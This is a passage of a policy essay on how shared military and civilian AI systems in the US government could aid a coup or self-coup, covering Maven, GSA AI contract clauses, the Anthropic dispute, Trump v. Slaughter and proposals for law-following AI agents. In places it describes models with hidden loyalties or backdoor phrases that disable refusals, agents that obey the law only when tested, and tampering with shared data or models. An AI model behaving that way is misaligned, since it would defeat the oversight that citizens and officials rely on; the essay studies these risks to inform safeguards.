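If officers in one headquarters planned a coup but commanded few forces themselves, they would need other officers to help them or stay out of the way. Shared data could show them which units were close to the capital and which had started to move. With separate systems, they would need accomplices in several places to learn this. A Maven account wouldn't necessarily show them everything, since classification and network permissions still limit what users can see.

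Plotters could also enter a convincing false report that a large garrison had joined the coup, and officers in many headquarters might see it at once. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS quotes, describes a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. In Singh's account of coups, officers side with whoever they think the others will support. A false report on a shared screen would be especially useful because each officer would know that the others could see it too.

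A shared picture can also expose a bluff. If the plotters announced that ten battalions had joined them, loyal officers could check whether any had moved. They would need reliable data, or another source to compare it with, such as a phone call to the garrison.

Integration may remove some of the people who would otherwise notice a problem. During the war with Iran, staff at Transportation Command built data feeds that appeared directly on Central Command's dashboard instead of arriving in slides and emails. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* also describes a tool that summarised a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds, work that had occupied four or five people for hours. The tool was presumably a great help in wartime, but those people had to look at the data and might have spotted a false entry.

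Human approval protects best against an order that is obviously extraordinary. If software recommended a strike on Congress, an officer would have every reason to refuse, however convincing the evidence looked. Approval protects less well against a false target that looks like hundreds of genuine ones. Officials say Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. We can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many people shared the work.

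Future systems could leave very little time for review. An Army targeting team that had processed 55 targets a day told GAO that it might eventually process 5,000 a day with advanced AI. If 20 officers each spent 12 hours a day approving those targets, they would have less than three minutes for each one. That might be enough time to check whether an image shows a missile launcher, but probably not to discover that someone has tampered with the data behind it.

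A faction may succeed without getting an attack approved. In Davidson's scenario, the plotter controls 10% of an automated force and relies on the other 90% doing nothing. A false report that the capital is calm, or that another unit is dealing with the crisis, could keep loyal troops in their barracks. A rule requiring human approval for strikes wouldn't prevent this, because keeping troops in place doesn't require a strike.

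### A leader who bypasses commanders

A president attempting a self-coup already has authority to command the military, but an order to a battalion normally passes through the defense secretary, a combatant commander and several lower headquarters. Officers at any of these can ask for legal advice, delay the order or refuse to pass it on if it is unlawful.

Suppose there are four such people between the president and the officer in charge of a weapon's crew. If each of the four, and the officer, has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the order has a 33% chance of getting through. If the president can send it directly to the officer, the chance rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, and real refusals wouldn't be independent. One general's public refusal might encourage other officers to refuse, or the president might replace him with someone who would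 comply.

A president could telephone a junior officer without CJADC2, but he would lack the work that the headquarters between them normally do. Their staff find out where units are, plan routes, arrange fuel and keep units from getting in each other's way. Shared data would let a small group around the president see much of what those headquarters see, and capable AI could do more of the planning for that group.

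The Pentagon is working on such AI. Hegseth's strategy includes a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The project would have to go much further before a president could run a large operation without military headquarters. But if it succeeded, he would need fewer officers to cooperate.

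The law alone offers little protection against bypassing. The president can direct a different chain of command, so an order that skips a combatant commander isn't necessarily unlawful. An unlawful order that skips commanders is still unlawful, but fewer experienced officers would have a chance to say so. A junior officer who received a strange order straight from the White House might still call his superiors. Unless their accounts had been suspended, they might already have seen his unit moving on their screens.

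The official who gave the figure of 100,000 users also said that the Pentagon was extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau, the federal body that coordinates the Guard. Guard troops normally answer to their state's governor, and the extension doesn't change that. But if their planners came to depend on Maven, a governor resisting a president might have to follow the crisis through a system that the Pentagon controls.

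Requiring human approval would do little to stop a president if he could give the approval himself. It would be more useful if officers he couldn't easily bypass or replace also had to approve.

### What autonomous weapons would change

The president in the example still had to persuade the crew's officer. If an autonomous weapon replaced the crew and obeyed him directly, the chance of his order being carried out would rise from 80% to 100%, unless the weapon could recognise and refuse unlawful orders. Giving several people command over the weapons could restore some chance of refusal. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but didn't require a person to approve every shot.

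Autonomous weapons would make false data more dangerous too. With crewed weapons, a faction has to mislead a person, who may hesitate or ask questions. If weapons can act directly on the shared data, a false report alone might make them attack or keep them from defending the government.

Command would also depend more on log-ins. Soldiers can recognise their commander's voice or wonder why an order came from a stranger, but a machine may accept any order with the right credentials. Someone who controlled the system that issues those credentials could therefore give orders without lawful authority. The Pentagon's separate identity systems may provide some accidental protection, since taking over one wouldn't automatically give someone control of the others. But they also make it harder for defenders to see who has access to what, which is partly why Ryan McArthur, a Pentagon technology official,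 wants to consolidate them.

If no crew can refuse, testing becomes much more important, since it may be the last chance to find a hidden loyalty before a model is in use. In his strategy, Hegseth calls for military users to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He had also halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to a Brennan Center report cited by Tom's Hardware. Feinberg's memo does promise more rigorous testing for Maven once it becomes a permanent programme, according to Bloomberg (2026). The testers would need enough time and staff to do it, and enough independence to hold back a model their superiors want to deploy.

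## Central rules on which AI models agencies may use

Defense Secretary Hegseth commands the armed services, so he can push new AI models into them. Civilian agencies have separate heads and mostly sign their own contracts, but a few central offices write their purchasing rules. A change in those rules could alter the AI used in dozens of agencies without any hacking.

### From an executive order to an employee's chatbot

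On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas".

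Officials had to turn the order into contract terms before it could affect any chatbot. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began on 11 December 2025 with memo M-26-04. The Vanguard USA reported that agencies had three months to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must include the order's principles in any new request for bids on an LLM and, where practicable, add them to an existing contract before extending it. OMB also wants agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract for default if the supplier refuses to fix a violation.

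The General Services Administration (GSA) then wrote a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for agencies that buy LLMs through its government-wide contracts. If the Labor Department orders a chatbot through one of these contracts, the clause requires the supplier to protect the department's data, pass that duty to subcontractors that handle the data, and let the government test the model. If the department dislikes the results, it can stop using the chatbot.

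GSA introduced the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal process for making regulations. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) instructs all GSA buyers to follow such deviations instead of the published regulation. Buyers can also add new terms to existing contracts if the supplier gets something in return. GSA plans to change suppliers' contracts in bulk for its Multiple Award Schedule catalogue, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

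The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. John Tenaglia, who runs its contracting policy, sent them to the Army, Navy and Air Force, several combatant commands and the defence agencies. One template helps an office decide what a supplier must disclose, and the others provide wording for contracts and requests for bids. Offices must comply with the principles but can adapt the wording.

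GSA's clause took effect almost fifteen months after Trump's order. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA asked for comments on two drafts and received more than 75 responses in the summer of 2026 alone. A captor who tried to rewrite purchasing rules this way would give suppliers, lawyers and journalists plenty of time to notice. But a president can also simply order agencies to stop using a company's models.

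### The order to stop using Claude

Trump gave such an order in February 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump's order covered every federal agency, including those with no part in the dispute. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts.

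GSA removed Anthropic on 27 February. The State and Treasury departments switched to other tools, and State did so within about ten days. There seems to be no public tally of how quickly the other agencies complied or which ones kept access. GSA couldn't have switched Claude off for organisations that ran it themselves, such as the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, but those organisations may have stopped using it anyway.

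Even this incomplete record shows that one order can reach departments as different as State and Treasury, which had different heads, contracts and tools and used Claude for different work. These differences gave neither department a reason to defy the president over a chatbot it could replace. They might have resisted more if Claude had been hard to replace or if the order had threatened their existence.

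A federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March. Capture Corner (2026), an unsigned guide for contractors, dates GSA's reversal to 3 April, five weeks after the removal. The court acted as a veto point, but only after State had replaced Claude. Five weeks might be soon enough to obstruct a self-coup that takes years, but it would be far too late if someone had removed a tool that agencies needed during a crisis.

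Anthropic had also challenged the supply-chain designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, so the California ruling didn't end the dispute. By late October 2026, the company was asking all of that court's judges to rehear the case. Companies usually ask for this after losing before a smaller panel, so a panel had probably left the designation in place at least once.

### How GSA's clause changed

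GSA published a draft of its clause on 6 March, a week after it had removed Anthropic. The draft would have required suppliers to let the government use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", which was one of the conditions Anthropic had objected to, as JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* points out. GSA had circulated an earlier draft in January, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), so the clause wasn't simply a response to that dispute.

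The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also barred an AI system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If a supplier's usual terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would take precedence. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that this would limit filters and other guardrails that exceeded legal requirements.

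These terms had two exceptions. Suppliers didn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agency and a supplier could also agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so they could have added a ban on identifying protesters if the agency accepted it.

Another March provision would have required suppliers, when asked, to do their best to implement any AI directives OMB issued during a contract. OMB could then have changed how AI worked in many agencies by writing a memo, without renegotiating any contracts.

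| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force since 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | LLMs, unless they are incidental to the purchase | LLMs that are a material feature of the purchase and directly receive or produce government data |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purposes and scope | A licence to use the model, apparently without the March wording |
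| Refusals based on supplier policy | Not allowed | No ban | Apparently no ban |
| Foreign AI | Not allowed | No outright ban | Suppliers must maximise their use of American systems |
| Neutrality | Detailed principles | Detailed principles | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |

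The broad licence and the ban on refusals probably didn't survive. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) found in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that both had been removed by June. The June draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

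The evidence about the final version is less direct. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a government licence to use the model but doesn't give the licence's scope. Mondaq (2026) compares the final clause with the June draft in some detail and doesn't mention either March term. Lawyers who advise suppliers would probably have mentioned it if GSA had restored either term, but the omission doesn't prove that GSA left them out.

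### Where a supplier can still refuse

A supplier can refuse a use of its model by declining to sign the contract, forbidding the use in its terms, blocking it with a filter around the model, or training the model to refuse. The March draft would have largely removed the contract terms and filters as obstacles. A supplier could still have declined to sign, and it wouldn't have had to retrain its model.

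Under the clause now in force, GSA's terms still override a supplier's commercial terms when the two conflict. But if the licence remains tied to the contract, the supplier can limit what the government does by agreeing to a narrow contract. For example, a company that sold a model for summarising benefit claims could object if an agency used it to look for the president's critics. It would have much less basis to object if it had signed a contract for analysing "public safety threats", so its best chance to veto such uses is before it signs.

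Even the March licence covered only lawful purposes, so it wouldn't have required any company to help arrest members of Congress. But a self-coup can include many steps that are lawful, or that government lawyers call lawful until a court disagrees months later. A supplier's own policy can be stricter than the law, so it could stop some of those steps sooner.

A supplier can enforce its usage policy only if it knows how an agency is using the model. Both the March and June drafts included "eyes off" rules, under which a supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, for instance to respond to an incident. These rules help keep taxpayers' and patients' records private, but they also make it less likely that an engineer will see a model compiling a list of journalists. A refusal trained into the model doesn't depend on anyone watching, so it may be a more useful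 safeguard than a policy the supplier can't enforce.

Competition weakens the supplier's veto too. As a made-up example, suppose each supplier independently has a 70% chance of refusing an abusive request. With one supplier, the captor has a 70% chance of being blocked. With more suppliers, he is blocked only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is 34% with three suppliers and 6% with eight. The Pentagon did find replacements for Anthropic. About two months after the break, it announced agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks.

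Buying from more suppliers can protect the government against an insider at one of them, but it can also help a captor find a supplier that will cooperate. A common rule could ease this conflict. If every federal contract required models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, a captor couldn't get around the refusal by switching suppliers. He would have to change the rule, find a model it doesn't cover, or tamper with a covered model.

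There are also good reasons to limit the supplier's veto. Nobody elected the executives of AI companies, and one of them might be the person trying to capture the government. An executive who could withdraw a model whenever he disapproved of its use could cut off the agencies resisting a coup. The Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. A company would be far less able to interfere in a crisis if its contract limited specific, named uses before the work began than if it had a general right to refuse.

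### Protection against suppliers, and pressure on them

GSA's clause gives agencies several defences against an insider at a supplier. Suppliers must keep government data separate from other customers' data and may not use it to train models without permission. They must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing an LLM, and report an incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days.

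An agency could use those 30 days to test the new model, or to let another agency try it first. If a model works through several steps, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps, which could help investigators trace what a corrupted agent did. Because agencies must be able to export their data in standard formats, they could leave a compromised supplier more quickly. A small agency would have trouble negotiating these terms by itself.

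An insider who has secretly altered a model won't report it, and the company that signed the contract may not know. Legal 500 notes that a company that builds a commercial model into its product may depend on the model's developer to tell it about changes and incidents. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to Veterans Affairs and uses an AI developer's model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. The March draft would have made the company responsible for that developer's compliance. The final clause calls for best efforts in vetting subcontractors, which is more realistic but will catch fewer problems.

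The clause lets the government assess an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Good tests might reveal that a model gave unusual answers about one politician or one company. If agencies shared their results, they could also learn about problems from each other.

But whoever designs the tests can influence what suppliers build. Suppose a senior official decided that explaining when soldiers must refuse an unlawful order was ideological content. A supplier that feared suspension might remove such explanations from the version it sold to the whole government. Every agency would still have its own contract, but staff at all of them would get the altered answers. The March draft did not require the government to show suppliers its tests, so a supplier might not have known which answers had failed.

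Outside experts were relieved by the final wording but still had concerns. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it left less opportunity for "political weaponization" than earlier drafts, though an official could still try to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected to mentioning ideological content in the same sentence, because people disagree about what counts as ideological. Suppliers must still provide documents related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists them.

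The right to suspend a model at any time has a similar problem. It lets an agency that suspects tampering stop using a model immediately, without first proving that the supplier did anything wrong, which is valuable in an emergency. But it also lets an official punish a supplier without finding a fault in its model.

The clause gives this right to "the Government", which in the March draft meant any body entitled to buy through GSA, so the right may belong to each agency rather than to one central office. If so, it disperses control somewhat, because a cautious agency could drop a model that others kept. GSA's other powers reach further. It can take a product off its catalogue, and GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) describes a separate rule that lets its contracting officers remove products or end contracts over risks they can't reduce. Those risks include threats to "government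 interests", which could cover a great deal.

Suppliers have some protection against this pressure. If the government ends an order for cause, the final clause caps what the supplier must pay towards shutdown costs at 25% of the order's value. The clause also applies only to purchases through GSA. An agency that buys an LLM under its own contract can set different terms, but it must still follow M-26-04 unless the model is for a national security system.

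### National security systems and the Super Intelligence Force

M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. DefenseScoop's account of the Pentagon's templates, which The Vanguard USA summarised, doesn't explain how they treat such systems. Because of the exemption, OMB probably can't change the AI in a targeting system the way it can change the terms for a civilian chatbot. This division of control would hinder a captor inside OMB but do little to hinder the president, who can dismiss both OMB's director and the defense secretary.

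The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump formed in October 2026, could bring the two centres closer together. It doesn't seem to have any published authority to write purchasing rules, approve models or suspend them. If its head, Jay Clayton, wanted civilian agencies to stop using a model, officials at OMB, GSA or the agencies would still have to act, and any of them could ask for a legal basis.

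Clayton may not need formal authority to get his way, because officials know he can take a disagreement to the president. The force also includes Emil Michael, who already oversees the Pentagon's main AI platforms. If Trump let the force approve models for the whole government, it could control which models are used in both civilian agencies and national security systems, something neither OMB nor GSA can do now.

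## Whether fragmentation restrains a president with authority over every agency

The officials who run OMB, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon all answer to the president. This suggests an objection to the claim that fragmentation protects against capture. The president may lawfully direct every executive agency, and whoever directs an agency directs its AI, so it makes no difference to him whether the government has one AI system or a thousand.

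In June 2026, the Supreme Court came close to endorsing the claim about agencies, though a president who commands an agency still can't lawfully use it for whatever he likes. The claim about AI may become truer over time, but for now people still do most of the government's work, and some of them refuse unlawful orders.

### Whom the president can fire

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Supporters of the unitary executive doctrine conclude that he controls the whole executive branch and that everyone who uses that power must answer to him. The main court cases have been about the president's power to fire officials, because an official he can fire at any time has a strong reason to obey him.

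In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's firing of Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. It held that the president could fire executive officers at will. Nine years later it made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only reasons the law allowed. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the commission's work closer to that of a legislature or a court. Congress could then protect the heads of other commissions in the same way. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single head.

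*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided by the US Supreme Court on 29 June, all but eliminated the exception. President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held six to three that the law protecting them violated the separation of powers. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and the majority considered all of this executive power. The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The dissenting justices pointed out that dozens of agencies have leaders with similar protection.

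The Court didn't decide whether Congress may protect the leaders of the Federal Reserve, the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or members of bodies that exercise no executive power from being fired. In a separate case that day, it ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official, Lisa Cook, argue her case before firing her. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that ruling narrow, so the Federal Reserve's long-term position is still uncertain. The position of ordinary civil servants is also uncertain, because the majority wrote that it wasn't ruling on officials who weren't part of the case.

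For government AI, the ruling means that an agency's official independence now restrains the president much less. The FTC still has its own staff, contracts and systems, but the president can fire the people who control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that it could give presidents more than executive power. Congress had also let independent agencies make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it expected them to stay independent. The president can now effectively use those powers too.

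After firing someone, however, the president still has to find a replacement who will carry out the order. Agency heads usually need the Senate's approval, though he can often appoint an acting head in the meantime.

### Command without legal power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman could have fired Sawyer at any time, and Sawyer obeyed. The steel companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure, and Truman gave the mills back.

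Truman had the full control over the Commerce Department that unitary executive theory calls for, but the Supreme Court still held in *Youngstown* that his order to seize the steel mills was unlawful. The majority in *Slaughter* cited *Youngstown* to show that the president is "not all powerful". A president who directed the AI in every department would have no more right than Truman had to seize a steel mill or a television station.

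But Truman returned the mills partly because he was willing to obey a court, and a leader attempting a self-coup may not be. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which the president directs. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter*, where she complained that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. The majority would reply that the president must still obey the law, however many people he may fire. Both could be right, because even if the law binds the president, there may be no one who would stop him from breaking it.

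Congress could restrain a president by refusing money. Agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated, so a president who wanted an expensive new system for tracking his critics would need Congress to fund it or would have to divert money from something else. This check is weaker if an agency already has a general-purpose AI platform, since using it for something new may cost very little. Congress can also impeach the president, and he doesn't command the state governments.

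Statutes can put duties directly on staff. Since 1998, federal law has made it a crime for the president or his aides to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a particular person. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. This gives even a junior employee a legal reason to refuse. But the safeguard depends on an inspector general who will act. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists mass firings of inspectors general among recent signs of weakening checks.

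The tax law is useful because only the IRS can open a federal income tax audit, so the president can't easily go elsewhere. But if he just wants somebody to investigate a critic, he may be able to choose among several agencies with their own investigators. Fragmentation then helps him because he has more places to look for someone who will cooperate.

### How an unlawful order fails in an agency run by people

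In September 1972, John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of Nixon's political opponents and asked the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and gave it to the staff of a congressional committee the following year.

Nixon had appointed both men and could have fired either, but this legal power was less useful to him than it might seem. Firing a Treasury secretary two months before an election would have attracted attention, and the next commissioner might also have refused. Even a willing commissioner would have needed employees to find the tax returns, open the cases and question the taxpayers.

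The Walters case shows that officials can stop a president, but they cannot be relied on to do so. IRS staff were not always so careful, and a special unit had been collecting files on activists since 1969.

People in an agency can obstruct an unlawful order. An agency lawyer can ask for the order in writing, which delays it and creates evidence. An analyst can refuse to pick out the names, an investigator can call a reporter, and a manager can resign and explain why. Alan Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars write in Lawfare that officials do these things partly because the law protects them from punishment for refusing, and because a later administration might prosecute them for obeying. Officials also have their own moral and political views. The abuses at Abu Ghraib and the secrets in the Pentagon Papers became public because people inside the government disclosed them.

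Fragmentation had little to do with Walters's refusal. Dean needed only the IRS, and the two men who stopped him belonged to the same department. Fragmentation matters more when a president needs several agencies at once.

### How the same order could succeed with AI

Suppose AI agents at a future IRS choose which returns to audit, gather the records and write to taxpayers. A White House aide asks the commissioner to target the president's opponents. The commissioner tells an administrator, who adds a few criteria to the agents' instructions, such as donations to certain organisations. The agents start sending letters that afternoon, without any analyst having seen a list of names or any investigator having had to decide whether to pursue the people on it.

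O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, warn that agents could select political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision. The victims would then find it hard to prove in court that the government had violated their freedom of speech. But a change to an agent's instructions could leave a clear record if the system logs it and someone outside the president's control can read the log.

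The same article applies the problem to a hypothetical from Sotomayor's dissent in an earlier case about presidential immunity, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the threat of prison a very powerful check. That threat doesn't apply to a machine, which may carry out the order if its developers have trained it to be loyal above all.

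AI also changes how many people know about an unlawful order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of them has a 3% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. An IRS that depends on human staff might need fifty people to carry out the order, while one that uses AI might need three.

| How the government carries out the order | People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
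|---|---|---|
| One agency, human staff | 50 | 78% |
| One agency, AI | 3 | 9% |
| Ten agencies, each with its own AI | 30 | 60% |
| Ten agencies, one shared AI system | 3 | 9% |

If a president's order involves ten agencies, keeping their systems separate restores much of the protection that automation removed. Someone has to reconfigure each system, and each agency has its own logs, lawyers and administrators. The work also takes longer, which gives a court more time to intervene before the harm is done. But if the president needs only the IRS, separate systems at the other nine agencies don't help.

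The 60% figure is probably too optimistic if the president is patient. He can choose the thirty people, or replace the ones he doesn't trust before he gives the order. A report also doesn't necessarily stop anything, because it has to reach someone with the power and the will to act.

An order also has to look wrong to the people who receive it before they will refuse it. When Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, several complied quickly, and their staff had little reason to see it as a question of conscience. A self-coup could rely on many such orders.

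### A president with an opinion on everything

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein (2025) uses the remark in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* to argue that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. A single person can't supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Officials can stall or misread an instruction, and many never learn what the president wants. Even a hard-working president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues.

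Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks AI could remove these limits. Developers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could run their memos, agendas and recommendations through it. If an environmental official drafted a rule on building in wetlands, the model could compare it with the president's energy policy and suggest changes, even if the president had never thought about wetlands. His staff could periodically show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model when it got his views wrong.

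Rozenshtein's closest real example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal staff and spending. It used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Later it asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could search the rest of their messages for signs of disloyalty.

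Sorting replies to an email is a much smaller task than steering every decision in the government. Rozenshtein says existing tools can do what he describes, but he gives no example of an agency that has used them to build a president's preferences into its decisions. The model would also have to predict the president's views correctly on subjects the president had never discussed, and officials might learn to write memos that passed its review without changing what they did. Still, he is surely right that presidents lack attention more than they lack formal authority, and AI could greatly increase the attention they can give to agencies.

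This makes fragmentation a stronger restraint on a president than the original objection suggests. If every agency had its own software, his staff would have to connect the model to each system, and technicians and lawyers in each agency would see them do it. If the whole government worked through one platform, a single change to its standing instructions might be enough. The president's legal authority is the same in both cases, but he can use much more of it with a single platform.

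A model that spoke for the president would also be an attractive target for tampering. An aide who maintained it, or an engineer at its supplier, could alter its advice and influence every agency in the president's name. Officials would have trouble noticing the change, especially if the model often gave opinions the president had never expressed.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* raises the opposite worry, that automation could make the bureaucracy harder to get rid of. This could happen if an agency came to depend on a system that nobody left on its staff could replace. A new president might then struggle to undo his predecessor's choices, including any loyalty that the predecessor had built into the system.

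### Is obstruction legitimate?

The majority in *Slaughter* relied heavily on the point that Americans elect their president but not the officials who slow him down. When officials answer to the president, voters know whom to blame for bad decisions and can vote him out. The Supreme Court also argued that an agency free of the president isn't free of politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress.

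By this reasoning, Rozenshtein's model might be good for democracy, since every minor decision would follow the wishes of someone the whole country had elected. Rozenshtein raises this argument and thinks it shows where the unitary executive leads if people take it seriously. He would rather keep some professional independence and disagreement, even if that makes government less efficient. His Lawfare article is more open about that tradeoff. He and his co-authors see significant benefits in helping presidents carry out their policies, and they disagree among themselves about how large a role AI should have.

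The democratic argument is strong when the order is lawful. An official who delays a housing policy because she voted for the other candidate does nothing to prevent a coup. The argument is much weaker when the order is unlawful, because the voters also elected the Congress that wrote the law. It fails in a self-coup, where the president is trying to stop voters from removing him.

Fragmentation into incompatible software slows down a lawful vaccination programme as much as an unlawful roundup of journalists. A better safeguard would leave the president free to set policy and stop him only when he broke the law.

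### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose to train this distinction into AI agents. A law-following agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for him. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it seemed likely to harm its user more than help him. Companies could well find customers for henchmen, so law-following agents won't necessarily become the norm by default.

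The proposal borrows from the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents must follow their employer's lawful instructions but have no duty to follow unlawful ones. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though the extent of that right is unclear. The law now imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so O'Keefe et al. would create a category of "legal actors" with duties but no rights. An AI agent wouldn't have to obey every minor regulation. The most important laws would be the Constitution, the central parts of the criminal law and basic protections against injury.

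Suing the government after an AI agent breaks the law would often be too late, and various immunities protect the government and its officials from such suits. O'Keefe et al. therefore want agents tested before agencies deploy them in roles that threaten people's lives or liberty. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make these tests a condition of funding. An agent that investigates or imprisons people would need a test, but one that writes leaflets for national parks might not. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) goes further and proposes that Congress approve the use of advanced AI in the executive functions most open to abuse.

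One part of the proposal would make separate systems more useful by letting government AI agents refuse to work with any agent that couldn't prove it was law-following. If a compromised agent at the White House asked the IRS for information about the president's opponents, the IRS's agent could refuse. This would work only if the IRS controlled its own agent and the president's aides couldn't change that agent's settings.

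Developers don't yet know how to guarantee such behaviour. An agent might obey the law during a test and break it when nobody is watching. It might have a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that turns off its refusals. The president could also order agencies to replace it. If all agencies used the same model, one update could remove the refusals everywhere. Using different models with different testers would make this harder, though the president could fire many of the testers.

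### Who settles what the law is

Suppose a president declares an emergency and tells several agencies to search Americans' private messages to find possible saboteurs. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, writes an opinion that the searches are legal. Civil liberties groups think they plainly violate the Constitution, but no court has ruled. Should a law-following agent carry them out?

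If AI agents that refuse illegal orders must accept the government's interpretation of the law, the president can remove that safeguard with a legal memo. The same memo would lead agents in every agency to begin complying at the same time. This is a realistic danger. An order that Trump signed in February 2025 makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. Rozenshtein and his co-authors also warn in Lawfare that recent administrations have increasingly used opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel to protect officials who take legally doubtful actions.

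If the agent makes its own judgement, it could refuse, but then a company's training decisions would have overruled an elected president on a disputed legal question, perhaps during a real emergency. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that it is constitutionally unsettled whether Congress can require agents to follow the law, because such a requirement might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but they worry about a Supreme Court sympathetic to presidential power. They wrote that more than a year before *Slaughter*.

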